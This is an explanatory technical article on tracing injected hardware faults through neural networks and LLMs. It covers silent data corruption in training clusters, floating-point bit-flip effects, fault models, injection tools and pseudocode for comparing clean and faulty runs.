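# Tracing how an injected fault propagates through a deep-learning model

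## Faults, errors and the computations of a neural network

Fault tracing is a way to find out what a hardware error does to a neural network. An engineer deliberately corrupts one value inside the network, which is called fault injection, and lets the rest of the computation run. The engineer then compares every later result with the same result from an undisturbed run, called the clean run or golden run. The comparison shows how far the error spread, whether it grew or faded, and whether the output was wrong. Researchers used the method on supercomputer programs for years, then applied it to neural networks once people began putting these networks into cars and training them on thousands of chips at a time.

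### From fault to failure

The field distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the physical cause of a problem, such as a defective circuit. An error is a wrong value inside the computation. A failure is a wrong result that reaches the user or the surrounding system. The standard source for these terms is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes a chain in which activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns an error into a failure, and the failure of one component can cause a fault in the next.

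In a case from Facebook's data centres, a hardware fault caused an error that led to a failure. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that computed the size of each stored file before decompressing it, and skipped any file of size zero. Files began to go missing from the output database. Engineers eventually traced the problem to a single processor core, number 59, on one machine. When a program computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53 on that core, the result was 0 instead of 156, though the same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1 to the power 52. The machine's system logs showed no trace of the problem. The fault was the defect in core 59, the error was the incorrect zero, and the failure was the lost data.

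Most faults don't get that far. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, use a set of outcome classes from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, and add one for programs that never finish. With crashes included, the possibilities are these:

- The output is unaffected. The fault produced no error, or a later step removed it (the fault is masked, or benign).
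- Protective hardware detects the error and repairs it.
- Protective hardware detects the error but cannot repair it.
- The program crashes or hangs.
- The output is wrong and nothing raises an alarm. This is silent data corruption, or SDC.

Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU (the type of chip that runs most neural networks) with one logic gate's signal stuck at 0 or 1. They recorded a hang if a program took more than twice its normal time, and a detected error if the chip raised an exception. Otherwise they compared the output memory with the clean run's and counted any difference as silent data corruption (SDC). About 25,000 combinations of fault and test program ended in SDC and 28,000 in a detected error or a hang, so nearly half of the combinations that had any effect were silent. A bit-for-bit comparison is strict for a neural network, which can still identify an object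 correctly when its output changes in the last decimal place. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, by Li, Hari and colleagues, gives the standard example of a consequential failure, in which a self-driving car's classifier labels a truck as a bird.

### How long a fault lasts, and where it sits

A transient fault happens once, typically because a high-energy particle has struck the chip, and rerunning the computation gives the right answer. A permanent fault is always there. An intermittent fault comes and goes with conditions such as temperature, workload or power supply. Manufacturing defects and ageing can cause both permanent and intermittent faults.

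Permanent and intermittent faults are hard to tell apart in practice. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, built a detector for SDC in the clusters where ByteDance trains its large language models (LLMs). They class every incident they detected as permanent because each was reproducible on the same GPU. But when they ran the same small training program 50 times on one of these GPUs, only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, then corrupted data again a month later. These look like intermittent faults by the definition that Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) adopt in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of SDC, but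 three of them computed everything correctly in the first experiment. A single correct rerun on a suspect chip is therefore weak evidence that the chip is sound.

Where a fault occurs matters as well as how long it lasts. A computation fault corrupts a value as the chip produces it, while a memory fault corrupts a stored value, which affects every later step that reads it until something overwrites it. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, imitate computation faults by flipping a bit in an intermediate result just after the network computes it, and memory faults by flipping a bit in a stored parameter.

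### What error-correcting memory misses

Error-correcting codes (ECC) usually protect the memory in servers. The hardware computes a few check bits from each piece of data when it writes the data, and tests whether the two still match when it reads the data back. The most common codes correct one flipped bit and detect two. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, the remaining errors are three or more flips in the same piece of data, errors on unprotected communication paths, and errors in computation.

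ECC does not catch errors in computation because it protects a number only from the moment it is stored. If a faulty multiplier gives 5 for 2 × 3, the memory derives check bits for 5 and treats that 5 as intact every time a program reads it. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting such errors by duplication takes twice the computation, and correcting them by a three-way vote takes three times.

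Field evidence is consistent with this. Of eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined closely, seven had faults in computation and one in memory. They saw no SDC from communication between chips, and suggest this is because the links have several layers of checking while the compute paths have few. In the memory case, a single bit flipped in a number that the training program had saved and later read back. ECC is designed to repair this kind of error but did not react, so it cannot be assumed to catch every error even in memory. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC itself had failed. The chip vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, caught two of the eight machines. All eight had already passed a round of stress tests, so the sample leans towards faults that are hard to find.

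### How often it happens

SDC is rare on any one chip, but large training runs use so many chips that it occurs regularly. The most cited count comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training its largest model on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six of them (1.4%) to SDC. Almost every paper also repeats an estimate from *Gemini* (2023), in which Google's Gemini Team wrote that at their scale they could expect SDC to affect training "every week or two". Later papers often cite this estimate as if Google had counted incidents.

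Newer reports give firmer numbers. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the same team automatically repeated any training step with suspicious measurements. They repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed hardware corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which 37 interruptions (5.5%) were classed as "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption". They traced all 37 to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. This category is broader than the one for Llama 3 because it includes any run that stopped on a NaN ("not a number", an undefined result), which can also have causes other than data corruption. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined four NaN incidents from one month of large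 jobs and attributed three to infrastructure and one to the users' own code.

All the counts of interruptions leave out corruption that nobody noticed. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, and only three showed up as a training failure. That is about one incident per two million GPU-hours with a detector running, or one per twelve million counting only the training failures. Llama 3's rate, six incidents in at most 21 million GPU-hours, lies between the two. The hardware and methods differ too much for a closer comparison, but it seems safe to treat the Llama 3 figure as a lower bound.

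### A network as a list of tensor operations

Following an error through a network requires knowing which operations it will pass through. A network works on tensors, which are arrays of numbers (vectors, matrices, or stacks of matrices). Some tensors hold weights, the parameters learned in training, and others hold activations, the intermediate results for the current input. Each operation takes the activations from the previous operation and produces new ones.

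Neural networks compute mainly by matrix multiplication. Each output is a weighted sum of inputs, $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij} x_j$, which the chip computes by multiplying each input by its weight and adding the product to a running total. A fully connected layer connects every input to every output in this way. Convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, also computes weighted sums, but it uses the same small set of weights (a kernel) at each position in the image.

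Between these steps come simpler ones. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Pooling shrinks an image-like tensor by keeping only the largest value, or the average, of each small patch. Normalisation rescales a group of activations to a standard size, for instance by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The last layer of a classifier produces logits, one raw score $z_i$ for each possible label, and softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

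$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The label with the highest score is the network's answer.

### Transformers

Language models use the same ingredients in a different arrangement, the transformer. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token by a vector. In the largest Llama 3 model that vector has 16,384 entries and passes through 126 layers, or blocks. A block never replaces the vector. It computes a correction and adds it on, twice:

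$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h'))$$

Researchers call the running sum $h$ the residual stream. Whatever a block adds to it, right or wrong, reaches every later block.

Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot products of a token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, scales the results, passes them through softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average the values. The largest Llama 3 does this 128 times in parallel in every block. Each copy has its own queries, but every 16 copies share one set of keys and values, which reduces the amount of data stored. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It expands the vector (to 53,248 entries in this model), applies a nonlinear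 function, and contracts the vector again.

Many recent models replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, which consists of many alternative MLPs (the experts) and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Most of the weights are therefore idle at any one moment, and a fault in them can go unnoticed. In one SDC case, Salpekar and colleagues found that 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. All 32 belonged to one expert in one layer.

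After the last block, another matrix multiplication gives one logit for every token in the vocabulary, which has 128,000 tokens in Llama 3. The model outputs the token with the highest logit, or draws one at random according to the softmax probabilities.

Text generation has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and stores each token's keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In decode, it produces one token at a time, using each new token as input while reading and extending the cache. Huang and colleagues treat the computation of the first output token as a separate stage, because a fault there directly affects that token, while a fault in the rest of prefill mainly damages the cache.

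### How the numbers look in memory

Nearly all of these values are floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign $s$, a group of bits gives the exponent $e$, and the rest, the mantissa $m$, holds the digits after the point. For ordinary values the number is

$$(-1)^s \times 1.m \times 2^{\,e-b}$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset: 15 for float16, and 127 for the other two formats in common use. Bit 0 is the least significant.

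| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | bit 31 | 8 bits (23–30) | 23 bits (0–22) | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | bit 15 | 5 bits (10–14) | 10 bits (0–9) | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | bit 15 | 8 bits (7–14) | 7 bits (0–6) | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The number −6.5 is −1.625 × 2², so its sign bit is 1. In float16 the exponent field holds 2 + 15 = 17, or 10001 in binary, and the mantissa is 1010000000. In bfloat16 the exponent field holds 2 + 127 = 129, or 10000001, and the mantissa is 1010000. The bfloat16 pattern is the first half of the float32 one, so bfloat16 keeps float32's range but loses precision. Float16 is more precise than bfloat16 but has a much narrower range. An exponent field of all ones represents infinity or NaN.

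A single computation often mixes number formats. GPUs commonly multiply bfloat16 numbers and keep the running total in float32, so an error may arise in one format and reach the next layer in another. The format also limits how much a single flipped bit can change a value. A flip in the mantissa changes an ordinary value by less than a factor of two, while a flip in the exponent can change it by many orders of magnitude.

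## What is injected, and how closely it matches real hardware faults

A fault model specifies which value in the network to change, how, where and when to change it, and how long the change lasts. A very common fault model flips one randomly chosen bit of one randomly chosen value, once per run. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but a damaged chip may behave quite differently.

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, spell out a much fuller fault model for experiments on LLM training. It has seven settings, which fall under three headings:

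- Place: the GPU in the cluster, the layer and component of the model, and the tensor. The tensor can hold activations or one of two kinds of gradient, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights.
- Time: the training step at which faults begin, and the fraction of later steps that suffer one. A fraction of 1.0 represents a permanent fault and a low fraction an intermittent one.
- Damage: the fraction of a tensor's elements that change, and which bits flip in each.

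Tyagi and colleagues based the errors they injected on simulated hardware faults. They held one signal at a time at 0 or 1 in Nvidia's own design for the H100 GPU, sampled each unit in proportion to its chip area, and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. A fault in a tensor core, the unit that multiplies matrices, produced 3 × 3 patches of wrong values with the same bit flipped in each. A fault in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but caused occasional large errors. A fault in a cache line corrupted a whole row of a matrix. Flipping a single random bit reproduces none of these patterns well.

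### From logic gates to stored weights

The most faithful experiments simulate the chip itself. Chip designers work from a register-transfer level (RTL) description, which specifies what every register holds on every clock cycle, and from a more detailed list of logic gates. An experimenter can force one signal in such a simulation to the wrong value, and the error then passes through the real design's arithmetic, control and protection circuits. This takes so much computing time that simulating a whole LLM training run is infeasible. Tung and colleagues used more than three million simulator hours on a GPU cut down to two processing blocks, running only small test programs.

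Simulators that model a GPU's main components without modeling its gates are faster, but they can still be orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, according to *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They also tend to represent old designs, because manufacturers keep the internals of recent GPUs secret.

Chai and colleagues instead corrupted instructions on a real GPU. They used NVBit, a tool that inserts extra code into a GPU program while it runs. A profiling run first lists the instructions the program executes. The injector then picks an instruction, a register it reads, and a bit in that register, and flips the bit during a second run. The error spreads through the rest of the operation on real hardware. It can also crash the program, an outcome that experiments on tensor values mostly miss.

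Altenbernd and colleagues wrote their own NVBit injector because existing ones handled single transient faults and permanent register faults, but not intermittent faults in computation. They corrupted only half-precision matrix-multiply instructions because matrix multiplication takes 42.8% to 96.6% of the running time of LLM workloads. They acknowledge that this does not fully reproduce a real intermittent fault.

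Instruction-level injection also skips everything that happens before an error reaches a register. The injector in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) flips one or two bits in the value an instruction has just produced. Many real faults never reach a register, because the circuits or the chip's internal organisation mask them. A failure rate measured this way therefore applies only to faults that have already corrupted a live value.

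Other tools work on whole operations and do not model the hardware. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) copies a network's graph of operations, and any operation in the copy can corrupt its own output. The user can set the output to zero, replace one or all of its elements with random values, or flip one bit in one element or in every element. The tool assumes that a fault affects only that output, not the weights, and does not recur. Injectors for the deep-learning library PyTorch use hooks, which are functions that the library calls before or after a layer runs. Huang and colleagues used hooks for their LLM experiments and found that injection added only about 10–15% to the running time.

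A hook can also change a stored weight just before the layer reads it. A single flip is hardest to justify as a realistic hardware fault here, because error-correcting memory repairs most such flips. Huang and colleagues defend the choice by noting that some GPUs and on-chip memories lack full protection, and that one flip is the smallest disturbance available for study.

| Where the experimenter injects | What the experiment captures | What it leaves out | Cost |
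|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates or RTL | Masking and spread inside the chip | Long, realistic workloads | Up to millions of simulator hours |
| GPU instructions | Spread within an operation, and crashes | Masking before the register, and most faults in control circuits | Practical for models of a few billion parameters |
| Operation outputs | Spread from one operation to the next | How the error took shape inside the operation | Slightly slower than a clean run |
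| Stored weights | Repeated use of one wrong value | Repair by error-correcting memory | Slightly slower than a clean run |

### Deriving a software fault model from a chip

Software injection could be both fast and realistic if engineers knew which tensor values a fault in each part of the chip would change. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) works this out for deep-learning accelerators, chips that mainly multiply inputs by weights and add up the products. It considers transient faults in flip-flops, the circuits that each hold one bit between clock cycles.

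Accelerators suit this kind of analysis because they process one layer at a time on a fixed schedule. Their data flip-flops hold only values that also exist in the software: inputs, weights, biases, partial sums and outputs. A bit flip in one of them therefore has an exact software equivalent, which depends on how many outputs use the wrong value before the chip replaces it. He and colleagues call this number the reuse factor.

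The main example is NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia, configured with 16 multiply-and-add units. All 16 receive the same input at the same time, but each has its own weights and keeps a weight for 16 cycles. If a bit flips in an input on its way to the multipliers, all 16 units use the wrong number and produce 16 wrong outputs at the same position in the image, one for each of 16 neighbouring kernels. A flip in a weight affects only one unit, but that unit may produce up to 16 wrong outputs in a row. A flip in a running total makes only one output wrong.

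Faults in control flip-flops need a cruder model. Some of these flip-flops govern a single result, for instance by marking a multiplier's output as ready, and He and colleagues represent a fault in one of them as a random value in one output. Others hold settings for a whole layer, such as its number format, and He and colleagues assume that any fault in these will cause a failure.

| Flip-flops in NVDLA | Share of all flip-flops | Outputs affected |
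|---|---|---|
| Inputs and weights on their way into on-chip memory | 7.3% | All that use the value |
| Inputs between on-chip memory and the multipliers | 16.2% | 16 |
| Weights between on-chip memory and the multipliers | 21.6% | Up to 16 |
| Partial sums and outputs | 37.9% | 1 |
| Control of a single result | 5.7% | 1, with a random value |
| Control of a whole layer | 11.3% | Assumed failure |

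Flipping one bit in one output, the usual software experiment, thus corresponds to only 38% of the flip-flops.

He et al. checked the method against 60,000 RTL injections, 10,000 in each of six layers from different networks. About 83% of the faults had no effect on the layer's output. Of the 10,028 that did, 8,262 were in data flip-flops, and the software model reproduced the wrong outputs and their values exactly for each of these. For the 138 faults in the control logic for a single result, it identified the right output but not the right value. The method assumes that faults in whole-layer control always cause failure, which was slightly too pessimistic, as about 9.5% of them did no harm.

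The software version ran more than 10,000 times faster than RTL simulation. In the same study, He and colleagues found that plain single-bit flips in values visible to software underestimated the chip's failure rate by up to 25 times. They used FIdelity's own estimate as the true rate, since computing it by RTL simulation would have taken over 100 million processor hours. The method also depends on the accelerator's fixed schedule, so it would be hard to adapt to a GPU, which runs general programs.

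### The arithmetic of a flipped bit

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits and whether that bit was 0 or 1. Number the exponent bits from $j = 0$, the lowest. Changing bit $j$ from 0 to 1 adds $2^j$ to the exponent, and changing it from 1 to 0 subtracts the same amount. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, write the effect on the size of a number $x$ as:

$$\frac{|x_{\text{flipped}}|}{|x|} = \begin{cases} 2^{2^j} & \text{if the bit was 0} \\ 2^{-2^j} & \text{if the bit was 1} \end{cases}$$

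They give the formula for bfloat16, but it also holds for float16 and float32 if both numbers are finite and neither is so close to zero that the format stores it in a special way.

Take 0.5, which is $1.0 \times 2^{-1}$. In float16 its exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit ($j = 4$) gives 11110, or 30, and the number becomes $2^{15}$, or 32,768. In bfloat16 the field holds 126, or 01111110. Flipping the top bit ($j = 7$) gives 254, and the number becomes $2^{127}$, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flips elsewhere in the same number do far less:

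| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result in float16 | Result in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Next exponent bit | about 0.002 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.5005 | about 0.5039 |

All but one of these results are within 1 of the original value. The second-highest exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the number to nearly zero, and wrongly changing an activation to zero is often a small error.

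In all three formats, the top exponent bit is 0 for numbers with magnitude below 2 and 1 for the rest. Flipping it makes magnitudes below 1 far larger and magnitudes of 2 or more far smaller (in float16, 4.0 becomes 0.00006). For magnitudes from 1 up to but not including 2, the other exponent bits are already all ones, so the flip produces the all-ones pattern reserved for infinity and NaN. In both float16 and bfloat16, 1.0 becomes infinity and 1.5 becomes NaN.

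Unlike floating-point numbers, fixed-point numbers keep the binary point in one place, so each bit is worth a fixed amount. Flipping a bit adds or subtracts that amount, whatever the number was.

### Which bits do harm

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) were among the first to measure how much harm a flip in each bit does. They simulated accelerators running four small image classifiers, injected 3,000 random faults into each type of latch (a storage circuit similar to a flip-flop), and counted how often the network's top label changed. With floating-point numbers, only flips in the high exponent bits had much effect, and flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0. They attribute this to correct values clustering around zero, where a change of sign or a small change in size makes little difference.

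In their fixed-point tests, the harm from a bit flip depended heavily on the number format. They compared two 32-bit formats in the CaffeNet classifier, and flipping the 30th bit changed the top label in 26.65% of runs with one format and 0.22% with the other. The first format has 21 bits before the binary point and the second has five, so the same bit is worth 65,536 times as much in the first. These networks are long out of date, but newer ones are also exposed to very large errors if their format can represent numbers far larger than they need. He et al. also found that larger errors did more harm. When a fault in a float16 classifier changed one output of a layer by 100 or less, the final answer was wrong less than 4% of the time, compared with more than 45% for larger changes.

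Huang and colleagues found that flips in one bit harm LLM performance far more than flips in any other. They injected computation faults into Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini during prefill and tested it on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The model scored 84.00 without faults, 62.79 with flips in bit 14 (the top exponent bit of float16), and between 80.46 and 92.89 with flips in the other bits.

The upper end of that range is suspicious because it would mean the faults improved the model by almost nine points. On a fixed set of questions, a score of 92.89 would require the faults to correct at least 56% of the clean model's wrong answers, even if they changed no right answers. Stray bit flips are very unlikely to do that. A different sample of questions, noise in answer extraction, or a misprint seems more plausible. Huang and colleagues also report the scores without a margin of error. Until someone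 explains the discrepancy, differences of a few points between the other 15 bits mean little. The 21-point drop for bit 14 is much larger, and Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other models and on a second benchmark.

Their main experiment used random bits with the same model, benchmark and stage, and the average score was 82.71. If each of the 16 bits was equally likely to be chosen and bit 14 scored 62.79, the other 15 must have averaged about 84.0, the same as the clean model. This rough check suggests that nearly all the measured loss came from bit 14.

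That would also explain why two flips are worse than one, since two random flips in a 16-bit number are twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit. Across 13 tasks, Phi's average score was 65.5 without faults, 63.97 with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.92 with two. The loss more than doubled, from about 1.6 points to 3.6, though Huang and colleagues call the second drop slight.

Huang and colleagues rank the number formats by how well the model recovers from errors. Quantised integers (small whole numbers that represent rescaled values) come first, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Huang and colleagues attribute bfloat16's last place to its large exponent field. That explains why it ranks below float16, but not why it ranks below float32, whose exponent field is the same size. The fault model is a likelier reason for the gap to float32, because a random flip lands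 in the exponent half the time in bfloat16 (8 bits of 16) and a quarter of the time in float32 (8 bits of 32). The ranking would change if real faults were not equally likely to hit every bit.

### What damaged circuits produce

The gate-level simulations of Tung and colleagues suggest that real faults do not. Their 63 small test programs covered addition, multiplication and matrix multiplication in several number formats, with generated test sequences as inputs. Across the 25,000 silent cases they found 600 million wrong values, an average of 24,000 per case, and sorted them into three types:

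| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Set to zero | 50.68% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |
| Other bit flips | 48.31% |

Among the other bit flips, single-bit changes made up at most 40% for any hardware unit, whereas an earlier study of CPUs in Alibaba's data centres reported 72–98%. The lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, which Tung and colleagues attribute to the simpler circuits that handle exponents. The bit that did the most damage in the LLM experiments is an exponent bit.

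The percentages count wrong values, so they give most weight to the faults that corrupt the most data. Faults in control circuits often corrupted 20–75% of the output of one processing block, mostly leaving zeros. Faults in arithmetic units each corrupted fewer values, but these units take up most of the chip's area and so account for most of the faults. Tung and colleagues think many of the zeros appeared because the output memory was initially set to zero and the faulty GPU never wrote a result to it. In a real program, that memory might still hold numbers from an earlier computation instead of zeros.

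The low share of NaNs and infinities may not carry over to neural networks either. Tung and colleagues argue that these values are rare partly because a typical number is many bit flips away from an exponent of all ones. However, a number between 1 and 2 is only one flip away.

All these faults were permanent. A stuck signal can corrupt every operation that passes through it, and can disturb a running total repeatedly before the result reaches memory. Many values are therefore more likely to go wrong, with several bits differing in each. A transient fault acts once, often in a storage circuit, and may leave a single flipped bit. Tung and colleagues say that memory bit flips can represent transient faults. The study therefore gives no reliable estimate of how many bits or values a transient fault would change. It may still help identify which bits are exposed, because a brief error at the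 same gate would travel along the same wires.

Single-bit flips may also be a poor model of transient faults. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) uses a fault model derived from experiments that exposed GPUs to particle beams and from RTL simulations. In those experiments and simulations, a single transient fault corrupted several elements of a convolution's output, in a block, along a line or scattered at random. The sizes of the errors did not match those that random values or single-bit flips would produce.

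One remedy is to draw injected errors from measured patterns. Tung and colleagues propose a template that first selects zeros, special values or other flips, then places the errors at the regular spacing they saw in memory. Tyagi and colleagues replay their recorded patterns during training, but they pick the faulty steps at random, and real defects seem to affect steps less randomly.

### Defective GPUs in service

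The best evidence on real defects comes from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters that had been confirmed as sources of silent data corruption (SDC). Ten had failed offline tests that used real workloads, and the other 13 had caused trouble during training.

Most of the faulty GPUs had worked at first. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the cases. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more of them over time. The vendor's analysis suggests that the cause is ageing, in which heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

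The errors depended strongly on what the GPU was computing. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication in six number formats:

| GPU | float32 | float64 | bfloat16 | float16 | TF32 | int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct | correct |
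| 4 | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |

None of the four chips failed in bfloat16 or float16, the formats that LLM experiments usually corrupt. But four chips are too few to conclude that those formats are safe, especially since some of the other 19 first went wrong in different operations, such as attention or normalisation.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the size of the inputs on three GPUs. With float32 numbers, two of the GPUs gave wrong results at every size, while the third did so only within certain size ranges. The third GPU's errors were below 0.001, whereas those of some other devices were very large. Neither error-correction counts nor temperature readings distinguished the defective GPUs from healthy ones.

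Some of these defects almost never corrupt a result. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had triggered the alarm and counted how often it produced a wrong tensor. The rate ranged from every replay on the worst GPUs to one replay in 100 million on the GPUs that failed least often. Synthetic stress tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs.

### From random bit flips to real risk

Many experiments inject random single-bit flips and report how often the model's answer changes or how far its accuracy falls. These results indicate the risk that hardware faults pose to the model only if several assumptions hold.

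Some hardware faults are isolated accidents, but others recur on the same chip. Cavagnero and colleagues estimate that radiation causes about one error per GPU every three to four years, or about a dozen a day in a cluster of 16,000. That is far more than the six SDC interruptions that Meta reported in 54 days, presumably because most such errors are repaired, masked or never noticed. The 23 GPUs at ByteDance, however, failed repeatedly. An experiment with one flip per run provides little evidence about a chip that makes the same kind of mistake for weeks.

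The assumption that a fault changes one bit of one value looks weak for GPUs. Gate-level simulation contradicts it for permanent faults, and the beam experiments do so for at least some transient ones. Even in NVDLA, where the fault starts as a single flip, it often reaches 16 or more outputs. Injecting random single flips probably understates the harm in this respect.

Choosing bits evenly, by contrast, probably exaggerates the harm per wrong value. It does so if nearly all the loss in float16 comes from the top exponent bit and real faults tend to leave the exponent unchanged. The size of the exaggeration is unclear because the gate-level figures come from permanent faults and artificial inputs.

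Real faults also affect some operations and inputs more than others. In the defective GPUs, errors were more common in particular operations, number formats and ranges of values. An experiment that injects faults at random averages over these differences, so it can miss a defect that corrupts one operation almost every time. Most of its runs can also test computations that a particular defect would never affect.

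The risk from hardware faults depends on how often they happen as well as how much they reduce accuracy. He et al. estimate the failure rate for NVDLA by multiplying the rate of faults per flip-flop by the number of flip-flops, then discounting faults that hit idle circuits or that the network masks. For an object-detection network, they estimate 9.5 failures per billion hours if the flip-flops have no protection. The safety standard for self-driving cars would allow this part of the chip fewer than 0.2 failures per billion hours.

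Huang and colleagues do not estimate the risk to a data centre. Their largest loss for Phi on BoolQ, 4.65 points, assumes that a fault has already corrupted a live value. Estimating the risk would also require a rate of faults per GPU, and the ByteDance results suggest that no single rate would fit all GPUs. A few defective GPUs may cause most of the errors, while most GPUs cause almost none.

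## How a trace is made

Once the fault model has settled what to corrupt, most of the work in making a trace goes into ensuring that nothing else differs between the clean run and the faulty one. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix every source of randomness.
2. Run the network at least twice without a fault and measure the noise floor, which is the largest difference between these clean runs.
3. Record a clean run by saving the tensor that each layer produces.
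4. Inject one fault into a new run on the same input.
5. Record that run in the same way.
6. Compare the two recordings tensor by tensor, from the point of injection to the output, and disregard any deviation no larger than the noise floor.

### Getting two clean runs to agree

Some randomness is deliberate, such as when a language model draws its next token at random or training software shuffles the data. Starting the random-number generator from the same seed makes these choices repeat. LLMFI, the injection tool that Huang and colleagues built for language models, avoids random draws by using greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit.

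The order of additions is harder to control. A chip rounds after every floating-point addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In float16, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 2,050. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Zheng and colleagues repeated one such operation many times and got results that differed from the average by up to about 0.003. When two logits are nearly equal, a small difference can change which token greedy decoding picks.

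Large training jobs also add up gradients from many GPUs, and the communication software picks an order that suits the available connections. A failed network card or a different cluster size can therefore change the result. In one comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) differed more between healthy runs on 64 and 128 GPUs than between 64-GPU runs with and without a defective GPU. The clean run needs the same hardware arrangement as the faulty run, because otherwise the differences between them can't be attributed to the fault.

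Zheng and colleagues removed these differences at ByteDance. They switched on the deterministic settings in PyTorch and the GPU libraries, rewrote operations whose order of addition varied, and fixed the order of communication. The time per training step changed by less than 0.01%.

If all this works, the noise floor is zero and a single differing bit is evidence of a fault. Otherwise, the experimenter has to measure the noise floor. Xia and colleagues repeated clean training runs of two small language models and took the largest difference in loss between any two runs. For SmolLM2-135M, this was about 0.0005 at the final step and 0.009 at the step where the runs differed most. They divided each faulty run's deviation by the clean-run difference for the same measure, so a ratio above 1 means the deviation was larger than any seen between clean runs. The largest difference tends to grow with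 the number of clean runs, so a ratio barely above 1 is weak evidence of a fault if there were only a few clean runs.

### Injecting and recording

LLMFI has three main parts. One defines the bit flip, another finds the chosen layer, and the third sets whether the flip is injected during prefill, at the first output token, or at a later token. The pseudocode below adapts LLMFI's main loop and adds hooks that save each layer's output.

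```
def run(prompt, n_tokens, fault=None):
    trace = {}
    if fault:
        fault.layer.add_hook(flip_once(fault))  # corrupt one value
    for layer in model.layers:
        layer.add_hook(save_output(trace))      # copy each output

    cache = model(prompt[:-1]).cache            # prefill
    token = prompt[-1]
    for step in range(n_tokens):
        out = model(token, cache)
        cache = out.cache
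        token = argmax(out.logits)              # greedy decoding

    remove_all_hooks()
    return trace

clean  = run(prompt, 20)
repeat = run(prompt, 20)
faulty = run(prompt, 20, fault)

for name in clean:                              # in order of computation
    floor     = distance(repeat[name], clean[name])
    deviation = distance(faulty[name], clean[name])
    if not (deviation <= floor):                # also catches NaN
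        print(name, deviation)
```

The hook that flips the bit must run before the hook that saves the output, or the trace will show a correct value at the point of injection. The final test has an unusual form so that it catches NaN deviations. A plain `deviation > floor` is false when the deviation is NaN, so it would skip the tensors with the worst errors.

The function `flip_once` imitates a transient computation fault by changing one value at a single step. To imitate a memory fault, the experimenter leaves a corrupted weight in place for as long as the fault should last.

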